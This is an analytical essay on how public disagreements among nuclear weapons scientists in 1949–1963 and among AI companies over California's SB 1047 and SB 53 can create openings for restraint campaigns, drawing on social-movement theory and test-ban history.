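# Splits among Nuclear Weapons Scientists and among AI Companies as Openings for Restraint Campaigns

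## How a divided industry can help a campaign for restraint

A restraint campaign is an organised public effort to limit, slow or stop the development of a technology. Opponents of nuclear testing ran one in the 1950s, and people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have run another in the 2020s. Each faced an industry that understood the technology far better than most legislators did and stood to lose money, work or freedom of action if the campaign won. In both cases, people in or close to the industry publicly disagreed over the proposed restraint. Such a public disagreement, within an industry or among its experts, is a split. Campaigners should welcome a split only if it gives them an opening, meaning a change in circumstances that raises their chance of getting a measure adopted, but they tend to welcome one before checking whether it does.

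### The two industries

The American nuclear weapons industry had little in common with a normal market. Two laboratories designed the nuclear explosives. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller and his allies had pressed for a second laboratory to compete with the first. The University of California ran both under contract to the federal government, so their directors were formally university employees, though nearly all the money came from Washington. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineered the rest of the weapon, including its arming and safety parts. Private contractors did the manufacturing in government-owned plants. Dow Chemical, for instance, shaped plutonium at Rocky Flats in Colorado, and du Pont ran the reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Aerospace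 companies such as Boeing and Lockheed built the missiles and aircraft that carried the warheads.

The nuclear weapons industry had only one customer, the US government. The armed services said what weapons they wanted, a civilian agency (the Atomic Energy Commission, and later the Department of Energy) ordered them, and Congress paid. Campaigners had very few ways to apply pressure, because the public could not boycott warheads and the laboratories could not find another customer. But the industry also had a fringe of university physicists with security clearances, many of them veterans of the wartime bomb project, who advised presidents and knew enough to contradict a laboratory director.

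The AI industry is messier. Its central companies are a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train large models. Laws usually identify the frontier developers, those that train the most capable models, by how much computation they use in training and how much revenue they earn. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A rule that holds developers responsible for later misuse affects these two groups quite differently.

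Among the chip makers, Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers train on and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Both earn more when everyone trains more. The investors include venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, which have stakes in many small companies. They also include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have put billions of dollars into OpenAI or Anthropic while renting out computing power and selling AI products of their own. Skilled researchers have more leverage than most employees because they are scarce, many own shares in their employer, and they can leave for a rival.

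An AI bill affects companies with different products, costs and backers, so they have commercial reasons to disagree about it even if they agree about the danger. Los Alamos and Livermore also competed for design assignments, but a ban on testing would have hurt both in the same way.

### The measures in dispute

The limited test ban, a 1963 treaty, prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A comprehensive test ban would forbid all nuclear test explosions. The nuclear freeze was a 1980s proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

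The two best-known AI measures come from California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

### Divided elites as a political opportunity

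The idea that campaigners gain when the powerful quarrel comes from the sociology of protest, where it is usually treated as part of the concept of political opportunity. *Power in Movement* (Tarrow 2016) defines political opportunities as features of the political environment that encourage collective action by changing what people expect it to achieve. It lists four that matter most: new access to participation, shifting political alignments, influential allies, and emerging splits within the elite. Doug McAdam, another founder of political opportunity theory, has a similar list, which includes the stability or instability of the elite alignments that support a political system. *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper 1999) quotes McAdam's list in order to attack it.

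Tarrow argues that a split among elites helps protesters in two ways. It encourages groups with few resources to risk acting, because the other side looks less united. It also tempts members of the elite who are out of power to take up the protesters' cause and present themselves as champions of the people. His examples are the fall of communism in East Central Europe, where wavering officials joined the opposition once Mikhail Gorbachev had signalled that the Red Army would stay out; the transitions to democracy in Spain and Brazil; and the Sandinista victory in Nicaragua. These examples all involve regimes in trouble, and they do not show that a much smaller split, such as a trade association's failure to agree on its testimony, would have the same effects.

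Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, a review of the literature, describes McAdam's study of forty years of black civil rights activism in the United States. McAdam argues that activism took off only after outside conditions had changed: the cotton economy collapsed, black Americans moved to northern cities where their votes counted, lynchings declined, and the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. So many conditions changed at once that nobody can tell from this case how much a division among elites contributed.

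Tests of the theory across many cases have given it only moderate support. Meyer tabulates eleven studies that compare political opportunity with other explanations. Five support it, four go against it and two are mixed. Only two of the eleven measured changes in policy. One found that sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups get results from American cities, and the other found that formal political openings did less for women's suffrage than changing ideas about gender. Jeff Goodwin, Jasper's co-author, had a team read a hundred monographs on different movements and look for the four factors on McAdam's list. The team found at least one factor in 59 of the monographs, though Meyer warns that the readers often coded the same thing differently.

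A later table from Goodwin's project, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, marks divisions within the elite as clearly important in 24 of the fifty cases, most of them in dictatorships or half-democracies. Elite divisions mattered in seven of the 22 cases that the table classes as simply democratic. Neither they nor any of the other factors mattered in the American anti-nuclear movement of the early 1970s. So for movements like the ones discussed here, in a country with elections and a free press, a split among the powerful is a poor predictor of whether people will protest.

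Meyer argues that chances to mobilise differ from chances to influence policy, and that scholars have confused the two because they rose together in a few famous cases. In the American campaigns against nuclear weapons, they moved in opposite directions. Activists drew their biggest audiences when government policy looked most belligerent and the normal routes to influence looked closed, so they were least likely to get what they wanted. Their audiences shrank when a president embraced their aims and the State Department had visible advocates of arms control. Meyer also cites McAdam and Yang Su's finding that protest against the Vietnam War led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but not to vote to end it.

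An opening, then, affects a campaign's influence rather than its turnout, and the theory's point about allies explains this better than its point about splits. Allies on the inside can be what Tarrow calls "friends in court", or negotiators whom the other side will accept. He cites William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups, in which having political allies was closely associated with success. This is a correlation, and groups that look likely to win presumably find allies more easily. Still, it suggests that a split does little for a campaign unless it produces an ally willing to testify, draft or bargain.

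Goodwin and Jasper object more fundamentally that the theory is true by definition if "opportunity" covers everything that helps people act together, and fails to explain most actual movements if it covers only a short list of political factors. They add that people who use the theory treat shifting choices as fixed structures. This second criticism applies strongly to company politics, because a company's letter of support for a bill is a decision that a few executives can reverse the next month, whereas California's constitution, with its veto, is a structure.

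### When the target is an industry

Political opportunity theory is mostly about states. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) tried to extend it to industries with the concept of industry opportunity structures, the economic, organisational and cultural features of an industry that make it easier or harder for a movement to change how companies behave. She studied the campaign against genetically modified crops in Western Europe and argued that the industry's make-up was a primary reason the campaign succeeded.

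The campaign against genetically modified crops benefited from a split over sales between the companies that sold the technology and those that bought it. The developers sold into a long chain of farmers, grain traders, food processors and supermarkets. In the late 1990s, processors and supermarkets began to drop the crops. The trade publication Just Food reported that Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé all announced within one week that they would phase out genetically modified ingredients, and that Tesco was the last of the big British supermarkets to do so. The European Union had already approved the grain as safe, and the supermarkets did not need to disagree. Their shoppers disliked it, their suppliers could provide something else, and a retailer that moved early could advertise the fact.

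One success can't show that industry structure was the cause, since European campaigners may just have been better at campaigning or had a more receptive public. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) partly addresses this problem by comparing Britain with the United States, where similar movements campaigned. The British movement effectively closed the market for genetically modified food, while the American one had a negligible effect. Schurman and Munro attribute the difference to how the food business was organised in each country and to the culture surrounding it. However, the comparison covers only two countries, which also differ in many other ways.

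Other scholars have since applied the concept to AIDS drugs and climate policy. Duck of Minerva's *Transforming Markets and Social Movements* lists four features of an industry that bear on whether activists can change a market: how many product markets there are, how globally integrated they are, how concentrated the industry is, and where its excess profits come from. Nuclear warheads were a hopeless target by any of these standards, since they had one buyer and no consumer market, and the industry depended on government appropriations. AI companies do have customers who might be choosy. But the campaigns over test bans, the freeze and the California bills all sought a government decision, whereas a supermarket can drop an ingredient without asking a legislature. The food case offers a narrower lesson, which is that companies at different points in a supply chain can want different things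 from the same restraint, and a campaigner should find out who they are.

### What happens when business is united

Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, examined American lawmaking since the Second World War and found that on issues that united business, business lost in the legislature unless the public was on its side. This is close to the reverse of an old axiom of political science, that power requires both resources and unity. It also challenges the argument so far, which assumes that a united industry is a formidable opponent.

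Smith argues that representatives become more responsive to their constituents when business is united, because companies tend to unite over the issues the press covers most, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability. Voters learn where their representatives stand on these issues and can punish them for it. Business is most effective when it acts earlier, using think tanks and similar bodies to shape what Americans believe government should do.

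If Smith is right, a restraint campaign with solid majority support doesn't need a split in the industry, and might even do better against a united industry whose fight gets wide news coverage. His argument may not fully apply here, though, because he studies business as a whole, and a dispute over one industry's rules may never get the coverage that a tax bill gets. His mechanism also needs voters who can judge the debate. Most people can form a view on dirty air, but far fewer could say in 1963 whether a seismograph can tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, or can say now whether a safety test on a language model means anything. On questions like those the public has to rely on experts, and if all the experts who work in the industry agree, they have a large advantage in shaping public opinion. A split probably matters most there, because the industry can no longer claim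 that everyone who understands the subject opposes restraint.

### Do splits cause success, or follow from it?

Elites may divide because a movement is already strong, a possibility that complicates the whole literature. In that case, the split results from the campaign's success, and a campaigner who courts dissident executives instead of voters has the causation backwards.

Tarrow concedes much of this. He writes that protesters create opportunities for elites, and that reform is most likely when outside pressure gives insiders a reason to advance their own policies and careers. The supermarkets fit this pattern too. Just Food guessed that Tesco was finally persuaded by a survey in which over a quarter of its customers, and a growing share, wanted no genetically modified food.

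The best evidence from inside companies comes from Germany. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied how six pharmaceutical firms there handled biotechnology between 1980 and 1990, while environmentalists, feminists and churches campaigned against genetic engineering. They used 295 newspaper articles, company documents and interviews with 18 participants. The campaign never won over the executives, who fought it in public and in private, and the law that parliament eventually passed permitted most of what activists opposed. But the campaign did divide the firms. Some scientists stopped telling their children what they worked on, and executives who had championed biotechnology became a liability to their colleagues. Chemists who feared that molecular biologists would displace them could now cite ethical objections.

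Delays also hurt drug companies financially. One executive's rule of thumb was that going 50 per cent over budget on development cut a drug's total return by 10 per cent, while launching a year late cut it by 30 per cent. Boehringer Mannheim got approval to expand a plant in Bavaria within months, while Hoechst, in Frankfurt, waited four years or more and its $37 million plant stood idle.

Protest can produce a split, and here it plainly did. Hoechst and Bayer faced strong local activists and struggled, as the objection would predict. But Schering did well despite strong activists in Berlin, and BASF did badly although it faced weaker ones. Like Hoechst and Bayer, BASF had a large chemicals business, and so a board full of people with no stake in biotechnology. Schering was closer to being a drugs specialist. Six firms are too few to settle much, but the pattern suggests that outside pressure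 deepened divisions already present within firms and did less where there were none. Weber and colleagues themselves describe the campaign as heightening existing divisions.

Both industries also had splits that no mass movement caused. Physicists advising the Atomic Energy Commission argued against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, years before there was a popular campaign against testing. A group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, when few members of the public had heard of either company. The objection that public pressure causes these splits is much stronger when applied to positions on particular bills. If a company endorses a measure after the public has come to support it and it looks likely to pass, the endorsement may add little. Checking whether the dissent came before public support, and what the dissenter stood to gain, usually helps to distinguish these cases.

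### Three questions for every case

However bitterly insiders disagree, their split is unlikely to help a campaign unless it concerns a question that matters to the people making the decision. Senators weighing a test ban wanted to know whether the Soviet Union could cheat and whether American warheads would still work, and a physicist who called the arms race immoral had answered neither question. A governor may fear that an AI bill will drive companies out of the state. A developer can address that fear by saying it can live with the rules, but even a sincere warning from an employee about human extinction mostly doesn't.

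Whether a split helps a campaign depends partly on whether the decision-maker hears the dissenters. Much of the evidence about nuclear weapons was secret, so a dissenting scientist with a clearance and an appointment at the White House was as useful to a campaign as a great many dissenters who had neither. In California, a bill has to pass the legislature and then get past a governor who can veto it, and a company that impressed the legislators may not have influence with the governor.

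A split may not last until the measure is adopted and enforced. Tarrow calls political opportunities "fickle friends", and splits are among the more fickle because the other side can often repair them. In return for accepting a test ban, a president can offer the military and the laboratories "safeguards", which are promises of money, further tests and readiness. Those promises can outlast the goodwill that produced the treaty. An AI company can support a state law and later support preempting it with a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter.

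## Competing scientific advice and the test bans of 1958 and 1963

The Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in the laboratories held that American warheads needed further tests and that the Soviet Union would cheat on a ban. A president who doubted them needed other scientists with security clearances to consult, and such scientists were there throughout. In 1949 they made mostly moral arguments, without public support, and lost. By 1958 they had a military argument and direct access to the president, who stopped testing.

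### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who later helped found Livermore, wanted the United States to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start fusion in heavy hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to do so. The committee was a group of outside scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war. Eight members met on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the effort.

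The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb but supported other work on nuclear weapons, calling in the same report for more fissionable material and more work on battlefield bombs. Its members thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. They objected that its power would have no upper limit and that using it would mean slaughtering civilians. Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote in a separate annex that it was "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and proposed an international pledge not to build it. They added that existing instruments would very probably detect another country's preparations once they led to a test. Rabi made much the same argument to President Eisenhower in 1957.

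In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told President Truman that they could not finally settle the question themselves. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Nearly all of the argument took place in secret. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but most of its report stayed classified until 1974, and no campaign existed at the time that could have used it.

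Secrecy probably wasn't the only reason the committee lost. Truman mainly wanted to know whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. The majority replied that the Soviets were "by no means certain" to do so within a decade, and that the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reprisal if they did. The first part of that answer looked weak after the Soviet Union tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. A campaign using the committee's report would have had a strong moral case but a weak answer to Truman's main question.

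In 1954 the commission held a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty, where its lawyer pressed him on the 1949 advice. In an exchange quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The commission withdrew his clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Other scientists with clearances could see that voicing their doubts might end their advisory work too.

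### Fallout protest and its limits

The public campaign against nuclear testing began with an accident on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, puts the yield at 15 megatons, when the testers had expected 8. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died. Military analysts estimated that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles badly enough to endanger life. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that tests were harming anyone's health, while its internal studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food.

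Eisenhower was already uneasy, complaining to the National Security Council that May that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He thought a moratorium might put pressure on the Russians. But the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials insisted that the country had to keep testing to stay ahead. According to Burr and Montford, Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the commission, and the matter stalled for nearly four years.

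Opposition to testing grew outside the government. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project, calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity from its tests. Adlai Stevenson called for a test ban in his 1956 presidential campaign. In early 1957 protests spread across Japan against Britain's plans to test in the Pacific, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Japanese Protest Bomb Tests* (1957). After a speech in St Louis that May, Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, launched a scientists' appeal for an end to all testing. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* reports that the appeal gained 2,000 American signatures in two weeks. By January 1958 Pauling could take a list of more than 9,000 scientists from many countries to the United Nations.

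The signers included many biologists, who knew about radiation damage from open research and needed no clearance to discuss it, but they had no special standing on whether the country needed a lighter warhead. Most campaigners stressed the strontium in fallout, an argument that a government could meet without giving up tests. The Federation of American Scientists, which many veterans of the bomb project had joined, seems to have recognized this weakness. In its *Test Ban* newsletter (1957), it accepted that the health hazard was important but gave another reason for wanting a ban, which was that one agreement might lead to larger ones on disarmament.

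### The "clean" bomb

On 24 June 1957, three weeks after Pauling wrote to the president about his petition, Strauss brought Lawrence, Teller and Mark Mills, a physicist at Livermore, to see Eisenhower. They told him that they could already make a hydrogen bomb with 95 per cent less fallout and that further work would make the remaining fallout negligible. According to the newsletter, they also strongly implied that they needed four or five more years of tests.

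Their promise had some basis in physics. A hydrogen bomb normally gets much of its energy from splitting uranium, and the fragments make up most of the fallout. Replacing some of the uranium with inert material makes the bomb cleaner but weaker for its weight. Herbert York, then Livermore's director, had calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, had warned that making bombs cleaner would reduce their yield. The historian Gregg Herken reports both judgements in the notes for chapter nineteen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. He adds that neutrons from the fusion reaction make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive, however little uranium the bomb contains. Meanwhile, Livermore was designing a light warhead for submarine missiles that would produce far more fallout than earlier designs.

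Eisenhower was impressed. Two days later he told reporters about the prospect of "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, although he still meant to negotiate. He also suggested that America might share the technology with the Soviet Union, and outside the office Teller asked an aide to tell the president this was a bad idea. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had heard the same pitch, remained sceptical and urged Eisenhower not to change his position on a ban.

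The weapons industry was divided that summer, but the president hardly knew it. York's figures and Bradbury's warning went to the commission, and Strauss ignored the warning. The Los Alamos chapter of the Federation of American Scientists, which had over fifty members, did reply publicly to the three physicists. In a statement to Eisenhower and members of Congress on 23 July, it regretted that people might read the physicists' views as an attack on the disarmament talks, and argued that better weapons mattered little compared with the chance of avoiding war. The statement was brave for people who worked in a weapons town, but it answered a technical promise with a political argument. It would have been more useful to tell Eisenhower that the bombs would be too heavy for the missiles he was buying.

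### A second set of advisers

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, American scientists had the president's attention. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Rabi went to the White House on 29 October to propose a halt to nuclear testing. His group believed that the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect that early American warheads had shared. Because of this defect, a nuclear explosion high in the air near the incoming missile could make the warhead go off early and weakly. Rabi argued that the Russians might never find the defect if testing stopped soon, but would certainly find it if testing continued. He added that further tests would improve American weapons but let the Soviet Union catch up.

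Rabi's argument did not mention the evil of nuclear weapons or the strontium in fallout. Strauss, who was in the room, questioned its assumptions and said that the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake. Eisenhower asked whether the two groups respected each other, and Rabi answered that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Eisenhower then asked for the scientists on all sides to meet and settle their differences, including whether anyone could test without detection. Rabi added that his group wanted the government to study a halt to testing and was not yet recommending one.

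Within weeks Eisenhower had appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Rabi and Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos. The committee could advise the president without going through Strauss. York and Bradbury had had no such route in 1957 for their doubts about clean bombs. In 1959, *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* summarised the technical factors in the test ban talks and noted that Killian had not coordinated his views with the State Department, the Defense Department or the commission.

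### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study of whether the United States could monitor a test ban and what each side would lose by one. Bethe chaired the panel. The covering letter from Bethe, Starbird and colleagues (1958) lists eleven people, four of them from the weapons laboratories: Carson Mark and Roderick Spence of Los Alamos, and York and Harold Brown of Livermore. York had by then also joined the Pentagon's new research agency. The others represented the commission, the armed services, the Defense Department and the CIA. The panel was the closest anyone came to the meeting of rival groups that Eisenhower had asked for, though it did not include Teller.

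The panel reported on 27 March. Its findings, in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, were more favourable to a ban than anything Strauss had told the president. It concluded that seventy monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union and China, with mobile inspection teams and some overflight rights, could detect everything except some small underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Of about 2,500 tremors a year above a certain size, seismographs could identify some 88 per cent as natural, leaving about 300 that might be bombs. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958, though it saw room for large improvements in the lightest ones.

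Some of the report supported the opponents of a test ban. The members opposed any halt before the end of Hardtack, the test series planned for that summer. They thought the laboratories' weapons groups would deteriorate rapidly if the staff came to believe a halt was permanent. They could not agree on whether a ban would be a net military gain or loss. Herken notes that Herbert Loper, who spoke for the Secretary of Defense's office, strongly dissented, although the letter lists him as concurring.

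The Science Advisory Committee was less cautious. It met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April, without Pentagon representatives, and concluded that stopping tests after the Hardtack series would preserve for a few years a technical lead that the United States would otherwise lose. The Defense Department replied that comparing warheads was a poor way to measure military strength. Two groups of qualified people now disagreed about how to interpret the same facts, so a president could side with either without looking ignorant.

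Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had announced on 31 March that it was halting its tests, and Eisenhower and Dulles were looking for a response that would embarrass Moscow. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversation of 7 April records Eisenhower musing that his press secretary's proposal for a conference on a test ban might "make Khrushchev squirm". Three weeks later Dulles asked a group of outside advisers whether better weapons were worth the country's moral isolation. By 17 June, according to his *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958), Dulles was approving more tests on the understanding that they left him free to suspend testing later.

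### Geneva and the moratorium

Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed that scientists from both blocs should first find out whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists met in Geneva in July and August 1958. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) shows that the American delegation was split in the same way as scientists at home. Lawrence opposed a ban, Robert Bacher of Caltech moderately favoured one, and James Fisk of Bell Laboratories was the neutral chairman. Bethe later recalled that Lawrence "surprised us" by his willingness to accept a ban. Lawrence fell ill at the conference and died in late August.

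The experts agreed on a network of about 170 control posts, which they thought could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They had very little evidence for the underground estimate, because the United States had fired only one fully contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton shot called Rainier. They had to extrapolate from it to larger and smaller explosions.

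On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Strauss had objected in person two days earlier. According to Strauss's memorandum, in Burr and Montford's collection, Eisenhower told him that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". The laboratories rushed through 37 more tests before the moratorium began on 31 October, as political negotiations opened in Geneva. None of the three powers tested between early November 1958 and September 1961.

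### The big hole

The two laboratories had begun to argue about underground cheating before Eisenhower's announcement. At a meeting on 13 August 1958, the State Department heard that Teller, by now Livermore's director, believed a country could muffle the seismic signal of an underground test. Carson Mark of Los Alamos disagreed. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, then worked out a theory at Teller's suggestion. If a country set off its bomb in a large enough cavity, the gas would push gently on the walls instead of crushing the rock, and the ground would shake much less. This effect, called decoupling, could in theory weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

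Negotiators were alarmed because a cavity could make a large explosion look like a small one. The American seismologists related an explosion's magnitude *M* to its yield *Y* in kilotons by the formula *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. A 300-kiloton bomb packed tightly in rock would then register about 6.1, and a 1-kiloton bomb 3.65. A cavity that cut the signal 300-fold would lower the larger bomb's magnitude by about 2.5, to the same level as the smaller bomb's. The Geneva experts had promised reliable detection only down to five kilotons, so their network could miss a bomb some twenty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

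The cavity would have been hard to dig. In July 1959 Bacher told senior officials that he estimated a 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres, costing $2 million to $4 million. The volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so 300 kilotons would need about 30 million cubic metres, a sphere nearly 400 metres across. The Soviet Union would have had to dig it deep underground and dispose of the rock without anyone noticing. John McCloy, one of the outside advisers on disarmament, thought the difficulties "almost insurmountable". Bacher was also sceptical, but he told the officials that the theory had survived severe scrutiny.

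Bethe and Latter, who were on opposite sides of the political question, agreed about the theory, and both defended it when Soviet and Western scientists met again in Geneva in November 1959. The Soviet delegates dismissed it, and one suggested that a cavity might make the signal larger. They also rejected new data from the American tests of October 1958 and proposed the formula *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y* instead. The two formulas agree at around 45 kilotons and diverge below that. For a 1-kiloton test, the Soviet formula gives a signal about half a magnitude stronger, so far fewer earthquakes could be confused with the test. Barth reports that the Americans counted 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide and the Soviets eventually counted 3,000.

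Later measurements reduced the cheating problem but did not remove it. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb called Salmon in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later it exploded a 0.38-kiloton device called Sterling in the cavity Salmon had left. The cavity weakened the signal roughly seventyfold. At that rate, a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one of a little over 4 kilotons, which is near the limit the Geneva experts had set themselves. So the physicists were right that a cavity could hide much of an explosion's signal, but their highest estimate of the effect was about four times too high. Sterling was tiny, though, and did not show whether a country could secretly build a cavity for a big bomb.

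Air Force analysts had significantly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, as Burr and Montford explain, and the Soviet scientists had been right to dispute the count. The analysts' work was so highly classified that years passed before a review found the mistake.

The president's new advisers also missed the error, and in January 1959 they announced the discouraging data to the public themselves. That July George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, used the faulty figures to brief Eisenhower, who concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". In December Harold Brown wrote from Geneva that muffling looked easier than anyone had thought. A second source of advice is a limited check when it depends on the first source's data. These advisers were also honest, so a campaign that had welcomed their help in 1958 could not stop them from reporting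 bad news in 1959.

### From the moratorium to a partial treaty

The pessimism about detection revived the testers' original idea of a partial ban that would allow underground tests. Teller had looked for such a ban in September 1958. In January 1959 John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the commission, urged Dulles to ban atmospheric tests and let underground ones continue. Dulles thought this politically impossible, but by April Eisenhower was offering Khrushchev something close to it. Khrushchev refused. In early 1960 the two sides came nearer to a compromise that would have banned all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt on those while scientists studied detection. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that was to settle the details collapsed.

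Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring, and the two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in two years. No treaty required either government to observe the moratorium, and only the fear of bad publicity discouraged them from breaking it.

Kennedy kept trying for a comprehensive test ban, but the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The Americans came down from twenty to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. In the summer of 1963 they gave up on banning underground tests and settled on a limited ban that needed no inspectors and was close to what McCone had proposed in 1959. The United States, Britain and the Soviet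 Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

### The hearings of 1963

The 1963 treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and Kennedy's staff feared opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff most. In April 1963 the Chiefs had argued that the United States could stay ahead only with "an energetic test program in all environments". Burr and Montford judge that the treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had testified against it.

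The weapons designers, next in importance, contradicted each other at the Senate hearings in August. Teller told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty was a grave mistake. His main argument was that the United States could not develop a missile defence without exploding warheads in the atmosphere to learn how they affected radar and other warheads. John Foster, by then the director of Livermore, thought the treaty was a technical disadvantage for similar reasons.

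Bradbury, still at Los Alamos, supported the treaty. He thought that his laboratory could do useful work underground and that the political gain justified the risk. Harold Brown, whom Kennedy had made the Pentagon's head of research, also supported it and had the best answer to Teller. He said the hard part of missile defence was finding the real warheads among the decoys and dealing with many at once, and that explosions in the air would teach engineers little about that. The Bethe panel, on which Brown sat, had made the same point in 1958.

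The four men who had directed Livermore since it opened divided evenly over the 1963 treaty, so the dispute was not simply Los Alamos against Livermore. York, the first director, and Brown, who served between Teller and Foster, testified for the treaty. Teller and Foster opposed it, and Teller described it as a danger to the country. A senator who wanted to vote yes could cite people who had designed the bombs.

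The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

1. a comprehensive and continuing programme of underground tests;
2. modern laboratories, with enough interesting work to attract and keep good scientists;
3. readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or national security required it;
4. better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

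Kennedy promised all four. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed.

The first two safeguards in effect guaranteed the laboratories' future, and politicians made similar promises in later fights over a comprehensive ban and laboratory funding. The United States conducted about 350 tests between 1945 and the end of 1963, and nearly 700 more, all underground, from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The treaty ended most of the fallout but hardly slowed the development of warheads. Burr and Montford even argue that it helped development by making underground tests routine.

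### How much the scientists' split mattered

Competing scientific advice mattered a good deal in 1958, because most of the other causes of that year's test ban had been around for years without stopping a single American test. People had feared fallout since 1954, Eisenhower had wanted a moratorium for about as long, and the Soviet Union had called for a ban since the mid-1950s. Two things were new in 1958. The president had advisers who told him that a ban could work to America's advantage, and the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

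It is hard to separate the effect of the Bethe panel's advice from that of the Soviet announcement, since the panel reported four days earlier. When the technical advice became more pessimistic in 1959, the moratorium still continued for more than two years, because neither Eisenhower nor Kennedy wanted to be the one to end it. The advice seems to have made Eisenhower feel able to stop testing, but his reasons for stopping, and for not resuming, were mostly diplomatic. Bethe's memory of presenting his report is consistent with this. He recalled that most of the generals and cabinet officers listened in stony silence, and that only Dulles, who already favoured a ban, asked questions.

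The split among scientists had less influence on the test ban of 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments and made them keener on an agreement, but it cannot explain why they agreed only to a partial ban, and talks on a comprehensive one failed again after the crisis. Kennedy mainly wanted to keep other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. A comprehensive ban would have served that aim much better, since a newcomer could learn to make weapons by testing underground. His aim therefore explains why he kept pursuing a ban, but not why the ban was partial. It was partial because of what instruments could detect. The Bethe panel had already called the existing American system excellent at detecting Soviet tests in the air, but nobody could say the same about small underground tests. Public concern about fallout also favored a partial ban, because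 fallout was most voters' complaint about testing, and moving the tests underground dealt with it.

The divided testimony then helped to get that treaty through the Senate. It passed with fourteen votes to spare, so Bradbury and Brown are unlikely to have made the difference on their own. The Chiefs' consent, given in exchange for the safeguards, probably mattered more. But if both laboratories had joined Teller, the Chiefs might have asked for more or refused altogether.

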